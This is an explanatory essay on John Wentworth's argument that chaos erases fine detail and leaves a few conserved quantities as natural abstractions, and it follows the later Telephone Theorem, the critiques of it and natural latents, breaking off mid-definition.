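# John Wentworth's "Chaos Induces Abstractions" argument

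## What does the post claim, and why was it written?

"Chaos Induces Abstractions" is a short essay by John Wentworth on why simple descriptions of the physical world work at all. In a box of gas, for example, molecules collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any small error in what an observer knows about them. Soon, even very precise measurements of where the molecules started are almost useless for predicting where they are now. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction. Wentworth claims that most physical systems behave in much the same way, in that a few quantities stay informative far into the future while chaos makes the rest useless for prediction.

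Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. A 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, introduces him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalising abstraction, and in it he explains how he came to the subject. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and keeping a model of its surroundings, but their equations describe just a dynamical system with occasional feedback loops, and nothing in them obviously corresponds to a goal or a model. Wentworth saw the same gap in neural networks, which people also describe as wanting and believing things but which are giant arrays of numbers. He wanted a way to recover a system's model of the world from its low-level dynamics, and for that he needed an account of what the things in such a model physically are.

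### Abstraction as information at a distance

Wentworth had published his answer the year before the chaos post, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020). There, an abstraction of a system is a summary that keeps the information relevant to things "far away" from it and drops everything else. Far away can mean distant in space or time, or separated by many intervening interactions. When someone types "4+3" into a Python prompt, the exact voltages in the processor don't matter to anything more than a few microns away, and what reaches the monitor depends only on the numbers that pass in and out. An astronomer predicting the path of the sun can treat every other star as a point, because at that distance only its total mass and centre of mass matter. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles part of the trip knowing only which highway they will arrive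 on and roughly when.

Wentworth's *Public Static* (2020) begins with a looser definition, in which an abstract model is anything that correctly answers some chosen set of questions about the detailed one. With the right choice of questions, anything can be a map of anything. For example, "I am going to play tennis" is an excellent model of an afternoon if the only questions allowed are the ones that sentence helps with. Bringing in distance removes most or all of the freedom to choose the questions, because the summary must serve every question about far-away things.

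The requirement has a compact form. Let X be the full state of the system, Y anything far away from it, and f(X) the summary. Then f(X) is a good abstraction when

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Once an observer knows the summary f(X), learning the remaining details of X does not change the probability of anything about Y. A summary that keeps everything satisfies this condition trivially, so the interesting case is a low-dimensional summary, with far fewer numbers in it than X has. In *Public Static*, Wentworth expects that case to be common because the variables lying between X and Y are noisy, and the noise wipes out the fine detail of X before it reaches Y. He illustrates this with circuits and stars but does not say why the noise should wipe out so much. The chaos post is largely an attempt to explain that.

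### The hypothesis behind the post

The larger idea is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) splits into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Human-Compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and speech, such as "tree" or "car". Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn roughly the same summaries.

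Wentworth regards Abstractability and Human-Compatibility as empirical matters. To test them, one would simulate something realistic in fine detail, compute what information survives at a distance, and check whether that information is small and whether a person recognises it. He thinks Convergence is more mathematical, although he expected to need experiments to find out which theorems to try to prove. He proposed training a predictor in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then looking for those abstractions inside the predictor. None of this was practical when he wrote, because the direct calculation means integrating over an enormous number of noise variables, so the first step was to find faster algorithms.

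The argument is relevant to alignment because of what humans value. People care about trees, cars and other people, and nobody cares about the quantum state of the world as such. Anyone who wants an AI to look after those things has to identify them in whatever terms the AI uses. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) illustrates this difficulty with an imagined computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of humans. The model predicts everything they will do, so in one sense it contains everything there is to know about their values, but no one could point to the part that is their values. Real neural networks are, surprisingly, easier to work with. Several kinds of network trained only to predict turned out to have a single neuron, or a single direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees.

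Wentworth's explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction, which any good predictor with limited capacity will tend to find. He saw about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of such systems ends up with a similarly simple representation of human values, but only about a 10 per cent chance that AI comes out aligned without any special effort.

Whether minds converge on the same abstractions affects a lot of practical work. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long reconstruction and critique of Wentworth's programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out that if human values are natural abstractions, much of alignment comes down to pointing an AI at a concept it already has. If only everyday concepts are, researchers would still have a far better chance of understanding what goes on inside a network. If minds do not converge at all, it may be worth training AI systems to use human concepts,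 which they would not otherwise pick up.

### Which part chaos supports

The chaos argument is a reason to believe Abstractability. Suppose the dynamics of most systems scramble nearly everything an observer knows, except for a few quantities, such as energy, that the dynamics conserve. Then those quantities are all the observer can usefully say about the far future, and a list of them is shorter than a description of the full state. Wentworth concedes in the post that how much shorter is an empirical question, so chaos provides only part of the support even for Abstractability.

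The idea that the world abstracts well has some support from elsewhere. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth imagines early scientists studying a sled on a slope. Billions of things might affect its speed, from the shape of the runners to the phase of the moon, yet controlling perhaps a dozen of them is enough to get the same speed every time. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the slides for an undated talk, he concludes that something like this has to be true fairly often or science would not work. A sceptic might not want to rely on the success of science alone, because scientists choose problems they can solve. But that success is at least evidence that the world abstracts well, and the chaos argument is an attempt to explain why.

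Human-Compatibility does not follow from any of this. It is encouraging that energy, particle number and volume are the quantities physicists use to describe a gas, but the gas example is weaker evidence about concepts like trees, and weaker still about concepts like friendship.

Convergence needs an extra premise about minds. Wentworth had already offered one in *Alignment By Default*, where he argued that a perfect physics simulation can carry every detail forward but real systems cannot, so they do well to keep only what matters at a distance. Chan, Lang and Jenner add another premise, that different minds mostly have to predict similar things. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction but not the movement of each hair, and the same would be true of nearly anything else the cat might chase. Both premises are sensible, but they are claims about what minds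 need and how much they can keep track of, so no fact about colliding molecules will establish them. Not everyone accepts the conclusion. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends the weaker view that minds come to share concepts under similar pressures and in similar environments, and may stop sharing them when the architecture or the training changes.

### A background piece

The chaos post appeared on 18 March 2021, according to LessWrong's *Abstraction* index page, one day short of a year after Wentworth defined abstraction as information at a distance. The phrase "natural abstraction" had already appeared in *Alignment By Default*, but the three-part hypothesis came later, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* on 6 April. The chaos post is best read as preparation for that hypothesis.

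In the April piece, Wentworth himself cites the chaos post as explaining "one major reason" to expect the low-level details of distant things to be independent of each other, given their summaries. His example is an electronic circuit. Once an engineer knows how a resistor relates voltage to current, the motion of the molecules inside it gives no further information about molecules elsewhere in the circuit. Later work tried to formalize the idea mathematically, including Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) and Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025), which addresses when one agent's concepts translate into another's.

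In a note at the top of the post, Wentworth describes the opening sections as a "bog-standard primer on chaos theory" and says that the rest mostly keeps to widely accepted ideas. He also says that he wrote the post from memory, left out some technical details on purpose, and would like readers to report mistakes. In the comments, one reader wondered whether there might be a set of natural abstractions that are properties of the universe itself, independent of the learning algorithm that finds them. Wentworth replied that this was possibly the best two-sentence summary he had seen of the hypotheses he was working on, and that he had written the post mainly as background, in the hope of making it more obvious why they "seem plausible at all". The post is best judged by whether it makes those hypotheses plausible, since it leaves out steps that a proof would need.

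### Locality, noise and chaos

Two years after the post, Chan, Lang and Jenner broke Wentworth's programme into a list of numbered claims. They checked their understanding with him in person, so the list is a fair guide to his views at the time, though they allow that they may have misread him in places. Several of the claims concern redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. The speed at which a gear turns is redundant because it can be worked out from any small patch of the gear, using the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axle. The velocity of one particular atom is not redundant, because it can't be recovered from distant patches. On this view, most information is not redundant, and the reason Chan, Lang and Jenner give on Wentworth's behalf is "locality, noise, and chaos", so chaos was no longer the only cause named.

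Locality means that things directly affect only their neighbours, so information about one place can reach a distant place only by passing through every layer in between. At each layer, untracked influences add noise to the signal and some of the information is lost. Detail therefore fades with distance even without chaos. A chain of normally distributed variables gives a rough illustration. If each variable depends only on the one before and neighbours have a strong correlation of 0.9, variables fifty links apart have a correlation of 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.005.

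Noise can also be far more destructive than that. In *Noise Simplifies* (2020), written eleven months before the chaos post, Wentworth asks whether the sum of a long list of random whole numbers from 1 to 10 is odd or even. Someone who knows every number can work it out, but someone missing even one knows nothing about the answer and may as well forget the rest. His everyday example is the weather. A butterfly may well alter the course of a hurricane, but so may every other butterfly, and a forecaster who cannot track them all can ignore them all without losing anything.

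A commenter objected that the example was rigged. If the numbers are drawn from 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 instead, someone missing one number can still guess the sum's parity correctly five times in six. Wentworth replied, correctly, that this advantage disappears quickly as more numbers go missing. With five unknown numbers the chance of a correct guess falls to about 57 per cent, and with ten to about 51. The objection does show that a sum's parity is an extreme case, because every input matters completely. A system less sensitive to its inputs loses information more slowly, but as Wentworth notes in the same piece, rough estimates of those inputs are good enough to model it.

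In the 2023 reconstruction, locality and noise make detail fade with distance, and chaos makes it fade faster. Chaotic dynamics magnify small disturbances, so each layer destroys more detail, and it disappears over moderately long distances rather than very long ones. In the chain above, if the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the correlation between the two ends falls below 0.005 after eight links instead of more than fifty. This is a smaller role for chaos than the title of the 2021 post suggests, although Wentworth did say in that post that chaos was not the only route to the same result. Without chaos, detail would still fade, but a summary could leave out much less of it and still be useful for predicting things at a moderate distance, which is where most of what people and machines need to predict lies.

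## How does chaos erase detail and leave a few quantities intact?

Wentworth works through the argument on an idealised billiard table with no friction, where the balls are perfectly round and lose no energy when they collide. Several balls stand in a straight, evenly spaced row, and a player shoots along the row with a tiny error in the angle. Each collision magnifies the error, until nobody can predict where the balls will go.

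### A shot along a row of balls

Suppose each ball has radius R, the centres of neighbouring balls are a distance L apart, and the aim is off by a small angle Δθ. The moving ball's path then misses the next ball's centre by about LΔθ. When the two balls touch, their centres are 2R apart, so the line through the centres makes an angle of about (L/2R)Δθ with the moving ball's path. The struck ball rolls off along that line. Wentworth therefore takes each collision to multiply the error by L/2R.

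That figure is slightly too large. It measures the struck ball's direction against the path of the ball that hit it, and that path was itself off by Δθ, towards the other side of the row. Measured against the row, the new error is

(L/2R)Δθ − Δθ = (L/2R − 1)Δθ.

The difference hardly matters for widely spaced balls, but for closely spaced ones it determines whether the error grows. A collision increases the error only if L is more than 4R, so that the gap between neighbouring balls is wider than a ball. In a tighter row, each collision shrinks the error. Gases easily meet the condition, since a molecule in ordinary air travels more than a hundred times its own width between collisions. Glancing hits also magnify errors more than head-on ones, so a real break shot becomes unpredictable sooner than this row.

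A pool ball has a radius of about 2.86 cm. If the centres are 50 cm apart, each collision multiplies the error by about 7.7. If the aim is off by one millionth of a radian, the cue ball is less than a thousandth of a millimetre off course when it reaches the first ball. After three collisions the error is still only about half a thousandth of a radian. After six it is about 0.22 radians, or 12 degrees. The sixth ball then misses the seventh, because it passes more than 10 cm from the seventh ball's centre and would have to come within 5.7 cm to touch it. A player who aimed a million times more accurately would get only seven collisions further.

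Multiplying a binary number by eight moves every digit three places to the left. A factor of 7.7 is close to that, so each collision makes about three more binary digits of the starting angle matter. This kind of sensitivity was known long before 2021. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), Maxwell described it in colliding spheres in 1860, and Poincaré later discussed it for a molecule in a gas.

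### Where the information goes

The balls on the table follow deterministic, reversible laws. Anyone with an exact description of the balls at a later time could run the motion backwards and recover exactly how they started, so the collisions destroy no information. This makes it puzzling that a very precise measurement of the start becomes useless.

Wentworth argues that an exact angle has infinitely many digits, and an observer measures only the first few. As the collisions continue, the balls' visible positions depend on later and later digits, which the observer never measured. The measured digits still carry information about the future, but mostly about details too fine to see.

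The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) uses the example of the baker's transformation, which stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts the result down the middle and stacks the two halves. In binary, each step moves the first digit of a point's horizontal coordinate to the front of the vertical one, so no digit disappears. Suppose an observer knows the first twenty digits of both coordinates. After sixty steps, the observer knows none of the horizontal digits and none of the first forty vertical digits. The forty measured digits are now in places 41 to 80 of the vertical coordinate, where they describe differences of less than a trillionth of the square's height.

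On the billiard table the digits also combine, so a leading digit of the later state depends on both known and unknown digits. Wentworth compares this to someone who flips two coins in secret and announces that they match. The listener learns how the coins relate but nothing about how either one landed. Similarly, the observer of the table ends up with a lot of information about the large-scale and fine-scale digits jointly, but very little about the large-scale digits alone.

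Predictions of the table's large-scale behaviour therefore approach a maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out one that fits what the observer still knows. The restriction to large-scale behaviour is essential because the Gibbs entropy of the full distribution over exact states never changes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. Physicists usually get round this by laying a grid over the space of possible states and treating all the states in one cell as the same. Entropy measured on the grid can rise, and it approaches its maximum if the dynamics eventually spread every patch of states evenly over the whole space. Philosophers of physics still dispute what justifies the grid, but for Wentworth's purpose it is fairly natural, because distant observers have only limited precision.

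### What the collisions leave alone

A collision moves energy from one ball to another but leaves the total unchanged, so an estimate of the total that is wrong by 1 per cent at the start is still wrong by 1 per cent after a million collisions. The later total depends only on the earlier total, not on the unknown digits of the angles and positions. Outside disturbances may add some uncertainty about the energy, but the collisions do not magnify it. An observer who knows the energy can therefore rule out every future state with a different energy, but can say almost nothing about which of the remaining states the table will be in.

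The number of balls and the area of the table do not change either. So far they have been fixed background facts, but they matter as soon as someone can add balls or move a wall. For a gas, the corresponding three quantities are the energy E, the number of molecules N and the volume V, and these are enough to determine its temperature T and pressure P. For a gas of single atoms, such as helium, treated as ideal,

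T = 2E/(3Nk) and P = 2E/(3V),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. An engineer can just as well start from pressure, temperature and volume, which contain the same information. These are the state variables of the ideal gas, and Wentworth's point is that the textbook model of a gas is a list of what chaos leaves behind.

Which quantities are conserved depends on the set-up. Total momentum is not conserved on a table with ordinary walls, but Frigg and Werndl (2011) point out in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity* that it would be if a ball leaving one side of the table reappeared at the opposite side.

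Wentworth later described a case in which even the energy becomes hard to predict. A pressure pad on the table releases extra balls whenever a ball rolls over it, so the final energy depends on whether any ball hits the pad, which depends on the fine details of the initial conditions. The conserved quantities still give the probability of a hit, and an observer who is even slightly uncertain about those details can't make a better prediction.

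### Other ways to lose the details

The post briefly sketches three other routes to the same picture, so the argument does not depend on colliding balls. One route, from computer science, uses pseudorandom generators, which turn a short string of random bits into a much longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one. A few unknown bits can therefore hide many others. The information is still there in principle, but nobody could extract it in a reasonable time. Wentworth says this assumes P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Pseudorandom generators actually require a stronger assumption, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

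The argument can also use distance in space instead of distance in time. When two people talk, chaos in the air between them wipes out nearly all information about individual molecules in the speaker before it can reach the listener. Larger vibrations get through because they are patterns in the density and momentum of the air, and collisions can only redistribute molecules and momentum. Unlike energy, these vibrations are not strictly conserved, since sounds fade, but a quantity that fades slowly enough can still be useful at a distance.

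Not knowing the state of the surroundings can have the same effect without any chaos, as with the odd-or-even sum in *Noise Simplifies*. The post illustrates this with the two coins again, one representing the system and the other its environment. A distant observer who is told only whether the coins match learns nothing about the system without knowing how the environment's coin landed.

### Growing errors are not enough

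Wentworth introduces chaos as the exponential growth of small errors. One commenter replied that such growth is not always chaotic. Suppose a biologist estimates that a dish contains 1,000 cells, give or take 1 per cent, and the cells divide every hour. After ten hours the error has grown from 10 cells to 10,240, but the population has grown by the same factor, so the relative error is still 1 per cent. The commenter suggested that any quantity whose relative error stays bounded could be a useful abstraction, which would add many growing quantities to Wentworth's list of conserved ones.

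The objection is correct, and the literature on chaos contains a more abstract version of the same example. Repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.1 drives nearby starting values apart exponentially, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on chaos does not count this as chaotic, because the values keep growing. On a billiard table, by contrast, the balls can't escape. Directions wrap around and walls send the balls back, so an error soon covers the whole range of possible values. The commenter illustrated this with the number 31.4, known to within 10 per cent. That is a rough but usable measurement, but the sine of the number could be anything from -1 to 1, since an error of 3.14 either way covers a full cycle.

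A system can stay in a confined space without being chaotic. Wolfram's *Billiards* describes a single ball in an empty rectangular box that visits every point if the right ratios are irrational. Two such balls with slightly different directions drift apart only in proportion to time, so a forecaster can predict their paths for a long while. Adding a circular obstacle to the box can make the motion sensitive to its starting conditions.

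What the argument needs is a property called mixing. Gibbs's illustration was a shot of scotch in a glass of water. After enough stirring, every part of the glass contains the same proportion of scotch. In a mixing system the dynamics do this to any patch of possible starting states. If A is a set of states that the system might have been in n steps ago, and B is a set that it might be in now, then

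P(B now | A n steps ago) → P(B) as n grows.

Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, argues that chaos should be defined as mixing, partly because exponential error growth fails to identify the systems that everyone regards as chaotic. On this definition, any sufficiently old measurement is practically irrelevant to predicting anything at a given level of precision, which is very close to Wentworth's claim about the far future. The definition doesn't specify how old is sufficient, because mixing only describes behavior in the limit of infinite time.

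Ergodicity is a weaker property than mixing. It requires only that the system spends time in each region of its possible states in proportion to the region's size. Every mixing system is ergodic, so a system that is not ergodic is a counterexample to complete mixing. Most mathematical results about typical systems concern ergodicity.

### Do most systems behave this way?

Wentworth says that most systems, by default, conserve some information and lose the rest to chaos, which he calls a "key idea from dynamical systems theory." This claim is well supported for his own example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that Simányi has given a general proof that the standard hard-ball model of a gas is ergodic. The usual mathematical version of the model has no walls, but Frigg and Werndl argue that walls should make the motion more random, and simulations of balls in boxes support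 this.

Other systems keep much more information about their starting state. In 1955, Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and Tsingou used a computer to simulate chains of 16 to 64 particles joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They put all the energy into the slowest pattern of vibration and expected it to spread evenly over all the others. Instead, it moved among a few patterns and, after a long time, almost all of it returned to the slowest one. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues, 2024) reviews later work on these chains. With enough energy per particle, the energy does spread evenly. In very long chains there seems to be no sharp threshold, but spreading takes longer as the energy falls.

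The Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser theorem offers an explanation, although applying it to this chain takes extra work. An integrable system has so many conserved quantities that each motion stays on its own doughnut-shaped surface, or torus, in the space of states. According to the theorem, a small disturbance destroys some of the tori, but most survive slightly bent, and a system that starts on one of these stays there forever. Between the tori there can be regions of irregular motion. As Werndl notes, any mixing in such a system happens only within a region, so the starting region can remain informative indefinitely, even though no textbook list of conserved quantities would include it.

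Frigg and Werndl show that the theorem hardly applies to gases. It allows only extremely small disturbances, and the limit shrinks as the number of particles grows, whereas molecules repel each other strongly at close range. For simulated gases with realistic forces, the evidence suggests that motion is ergodic on all but a tiny fraction of states, except at energies so low that the classical description fails.

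A theorem that Markus and Meyer published in 1974 seems to contradict Wentworth more directly. They proved that generic Hamiltonian systems, roughly the typical frictionless systems of classical mechanics, are not ergodic. But they counted a system as non-ergodic if ergodicity fails near even one energy, and their proof finds that failure close to the system's lowest possible energy. Frigg and Werndl point out that matter at such energies is solid or glassy, so the theorem implies nothing about a gas. Whether ergodic systems are typical also depends on which class of systems one considers. *Irreversibility and maximum generation in κ-generalized statistical mechanics* (2010) contrasts Markus and Meyer's theorem with one that Oxtoby and Ulam proved in 1941, in which ergodic systems are typical. Oxtoby and Ulam's class is broader than the physically interesting one and Markus and Meyer's is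 narrower, so neither theorem settles whether most physical systems are ergodic.

Solids are a more serious problem for the argument. The atoms in a crystal vibrate around fixed places, so the crystal never gets near most of the states that its energy would allow, and Frigg and Werndl accept that some solids are not even approximately ergodic. According to Baldovin and colleagues, glasses can retain information about their initial state for longer than any experiment lasts. Wentworth motivates his argument by asking why a short summary of the molecules in a tree or a car should be enough, and both are made largely of things that keep their shape. A dent in a car door, for example, will still be there a year later even though it is not a conserved quantity in the standard sense.

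The basic idea can accommodate this if "conserved" covers everything the dynamics leave unchanged. The ergodic decomposition theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, guarantees that the possible states of a very wide class of systems divide into parts, with ergodic motion inside each. The system never leaves its part, so knowing which part it is in remains useful forever. In a gas, the energy and a few other numbers may identify the part, but an integrable system needs a separate number for every independent way it can move. Even then, chaos may not erase the remaining detail, because ergodic motion need not be mixing. The ball in the empty box keeps its speed along each wall, and its position is also predictable for a long time.

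Another explanation for why short summaries work does not require chaos. In 1949 Khinchin studied quantities that add up a contribution from every particle, as kinetic energy and pressure do. When the number of particles N is large, such a quantity has almost the same value in nearly all states of a given energy. Its long-run average falls within a fraction of roughly N<sup>−1/4</sup> of the standard prediction for all but at most about N<sup>−1/4</sup> of the starting states. For 10<sup>24</sup> molecules, both fractions are about one in a million. Khinchin assumed that the particles do not interact, but Mazur and van der Linden extended the result to short-range forces. Baldovin and colleagues add the example of the Toda lattice, a chain that has as many conserved quantities as particles and is not chaotic. In simulations, its heat capacity still matches the standard formula. They conclude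 that chaos is neither necessary nor sufficient for statistical mechanics to work.

This means chaos explains less than Wentworth claims, but Khinchin's result covers only sums over many particles. Using it requires deciding in advance to ask only about such sums, and Wentworth defined abstraction by distance to avoid choosing the questions. In a mixing system, old details are useless for every question at a given precision, but in the Toda lattice they remain and would help answer questions about anything other than an average.

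## Has later work turned the argument into a theorem?

Wentworth's post leaves open how much smaller the surviving summary is than the full description of the system. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> molecules, so a summary only ten million numbers shorter than the full description would be useless. Wentworth thought real summaries were far shorter. Later in 2021, he published a theorem about what can survive a long chain of interactions, and for a while he thought it nearly answered the question.

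### A game of telephone

The Telephone Theorem takes its name from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Call the original message M₀ and the version after n whispers Mₙ. The messages form a Markov chain, meaning that each one depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it:

M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …

To apply this to physics, Wentworth chooses layers that separate a system from everything beyond them. The layers can be successive shells of air between a toaster and a distant thermometer, or snapshots of all the molecules in a box of gas at successive times. Physical influences are local, so none can skip a layer.

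One reader objected that in a real conversation, a listener who mishears can ask the speaker to repeat the message. The theorem can handle such cases, but each layer has to include every route the information could take, including the speaker's memory for as long as the speaker might still repeat the message.

The proof uses mutual information, written I(M₀; Mₙ), the average number of bits someone learns about the original by hearing the nth version. Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so this number never rises along the chain. Since it also cannot fall below zero, it must level off, and the loss at each step must shrink towards zero.

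Suppose that one step loses nothing at all. Someone who knows Mₙ learns nothing more about the original from Mₙ₊₁, because the messages form a chain. Since the step lost nothing, someone who knows Mₙ₊₁ also learns nothing more from Mₙ. A person who knows both can therefore use either one alone and must reach the same probabilities:

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁).

If fₙ(Mₙ) denotes the left-hand side and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) the right, then a quantity computed from one message always equals a quantity computed from the next, which is what Wentworth means by a deterministic constraint. This quantity carries all the surviving information because fₙ(Mₙ) is everything that Mₙ reveals about the original.

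Leon Lang's note *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves this for messages with finitely many possible values. It also proves the converse, that if such a constraint carries everything that both messages reveal about the original, the step loses nothing. Most real steps lose a little, so the equality usually holds only in the limit. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner prove that fₙ(Mₙ) converges as n grows.

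For example, suppose a message consists of two random bits. Each player copies the first bit exactly but flips the second with probability 10 per cent. After n steps, the second bit matches the original with probability (1 + 0.8<sup>n</sup>)/2.

| Steps | Chance that the second bit is right | Information left about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 bits |
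| 20 | 50.6% | 0.0001 bits |

The first bit is intact after 20 steps, or after a million. The only constraint left in the limit is that each player's first bit equals the next player's. Wentworth writes in *The Telephone Theorem* that, roughly, a long chain either preserves a piece of information almost perfectly or loses it.

In a gas, the constraints are the conservation of energy, molecule number and volume, the same list Wentworth gives in the chaos post. Chaos doesn't appear in the theorem, because it is only one of the ways a chain can lose everything except the conserved quantities.

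### Constraints that hold only in the limit

Wentworth says "the big loophole" in the theorem is that a constraint can carry information even if it never holds exactly. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third, then throws the third away. They cut two new pieces to match each of those, throw the old ones away, and so on. Each cut adds an independent random error of about 1 mm.

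After n rounds there are 2<sup>n</sup> strings, and a typical one differs from the original by about √n mm. Any single string therefore becomes a worse and worse guide to the original. The average length is much more reliable, because the errors in each round partly cancel out. The variance of its error, in square millimetres, is

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2<sup>n</sup> = 1 − 1/2<sup>n</sup>,

so the average is never typically off by more than 1 mm, however many rounds there are. No round's average exactly equals the next one's, but the gap between them keeps shrinking. Between the tenth round and the eleventh it is typically about 0.02 mm.

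Wentworth suspected that all constraints of this kind involve averaging independent errors, but he did not prove it. The loophole extends the argument well beyond conserved quantities, to facts that can be learned from many separate things. For example, *Abstractions as Redundant Information* points out that someone who doesn't know that pencils usually have a graphite core can find out from any of a huge number of pencils.

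### Does a constraint have to be small?

The theorem places no limit on how much information survives. It would still hold if the players in the two-bit game copied both bits exactly, and the "summary" would then be the whole message. This is Chan, Lang and Jenner's main objection in *Natural Abstractions*. Wentworth had written that low-dimensional summaries for most physical systems were now "basically proven", assuming his proofs held up, although he acknowledged that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. They replied that low dimension was what the claim was about, so a proof that left it out could hardly have established the claim.

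The frictionless billiard table is a Markov chain that preserves all information, because its laws are reversible. The theorem therefore allows a summary as detailed as the table's full state. To get a short summary of a gas, Wentworth has to add noise, and he uses quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies. Rounding the measurements would also discard detail, but rounded snapshots do not generally form a Markov chain, because earlier ones can reveal digits that the latest one leaves out. The theorem describes the form that surviving information must take, but how much survives still depends on the dynamics.

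Wentworth largely accepted the criticism. He said that intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as more or less implying low dimension, and that in hindsight this was "arguably not true in general at all". The Toda lattice, for example, has as many constraints as particles.

The theorem was still useful for his original plan of computing abstractions in simulations, because looking for constraints means solving equations, which is usually much easier than evaluating the integrals in the direct calculation.

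### Infinite chains and infinite collections

Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the theorem describes only infinitely long chains, while most useful abstractions matter at moderate distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. The same problem appears in the two-bit game if the players flip the second bit with probability 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent. After 20 steps, 0.86 bits of information about it remain, and it takes about 2,200 steps for this to fall to 0.0001 bits. The twentieth player would find the second bit very useful, even though in the limit it is lost just as completely as the noisier one.

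For finite chains, the proof implies that the losses cannot add up to more than the information in the original, so a two-bit message can lose more than 0.01 bits on at most 200 steps. That doesn't help much, because a message can lose information so slowly that the amount left seems permanent for a long time.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related objection to a different theorem of Wentworth's that doesn't use the chain. This theorem starts with a collection of variables. Someone picks one at random, erases it, draws a new value for it using the probabilities implied by all the others, and repeats this indefinitely. Information can survive this process only if several variables carry it. Wentworth claimed that an observer who knows the surviving information learns almost nothing more about any fact containing a finite amount of information from variables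 far enough down any list drawn from the collection.

Soares questioned Wentworth at length and found that the theorem needs literally infinitely many variables, and that in one case the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones. Soares had hoped to learn something about ordinary concepts such as windows, and he objected that there are only finitely many windows.

Flips of a coin with an unknown bias show how this can happen. With infinitely many flips, replacing one leaves the bias unchanged, because the other flips determine it exactly. With a thousand flips, the others give only an estimate of the bias, so each replacement can shift the proportion of heads slightly. After enough replacements, the final flips carry no information about the original ones. The same happens with any finite number of flips, however large, so the process preserves the bias only when the number is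 infinite.

Soares accepted that the theorem was true and thought someone could plausibly repair it. But he considered the lack of a finite version fatal for his purposes, since he already knew how to identify abstractions like energy in ideal cases. Wentworth replied that he had underestimated how hard it was to extend his results to finite approximations. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner much the same thing.

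### Sensitivity as the normal case

Wentworth returned to the gas example in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, which he had published by late November 2025. He now puts less weight on growing errors and more on the number of facts a forecaster needs. He argues that almost all functions become unpredictable when just a few inputs are missing, whether or not chaos is involved.

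Suppose a function takes a million input bits and returns one output bit, and a fair coin flip decided the output for each possible input. An observer knows the whole function and all but k of the input bits. There are 2<sup>k</sup> ways to fill in the missing bits, each with its own coin flip, so the observer's probability that the output is 1 is the proportion p of those flips that came up 1.

When k is large, p is very close to one half, with a variance of 1/(4 × 2<sup>k</sup>). For p near one half, the observer's information about the output is approximately

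(2/ln 2)(p − 1/2)² bits.

Replacing the squared term with its average value, which is the variance, gives

1/(2 ln 2) × 2<sup>−k</sup> ≈ 0.72 × 2<sup>−k</sup> bits.

With 50 bits missing, the other 999,950 provide only about 6 × 10<sup>−16</sup> bits of information about the output. If nearly every function becomes unpredictable when a few inputs are missing, we need to explain instead why any useful quantity remains predictable without all its inputs.

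A majority vote is usually insensitive to a few missing ballots. If a million people vote at random and 50 ballots are lost, the rest still identify the winner more than 99 per cent of the time. Wentworth recalls a result that voting functions are, in a certain sense, the least sensitive functions, but he says that a theory of abstraction would need a much fuller description of insensitive functions.

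The counting argument is weaker as evidence about physics. Specifying a random function of a million bits would take 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> coin flips, whereas the laws of physics are simple and local, so they belong to a tiny, unusual subset of functions. The argument makes sensitivity a reasonable default guess, but evidence that a particular system is sensitive has to come from its dynamics.

The comments on the post also raise a problem with treating every conserved quantity as a useful abstraction. One example is a long string of random bits whose "laws of physics" flip a random but always even number of them at each step. Whether the string contains an odd or even number of 1s never changes. This parity is a deterministic constraint, so under the Telephone Theorem, it is information that survives forever. But an observer who is missing a single bit knows nothing about the parity, as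 with the odd-or-even sum in *Noise Simplifies*. Energy, by contrast, is a sum to which each molecule in a gas contributes little, so leaving one out barely changes the estimate.

### When can one model's concepts translate into another's?

In their 2025 paper on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell impose conditions that parity fails when the parts of the system are its individual bits. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

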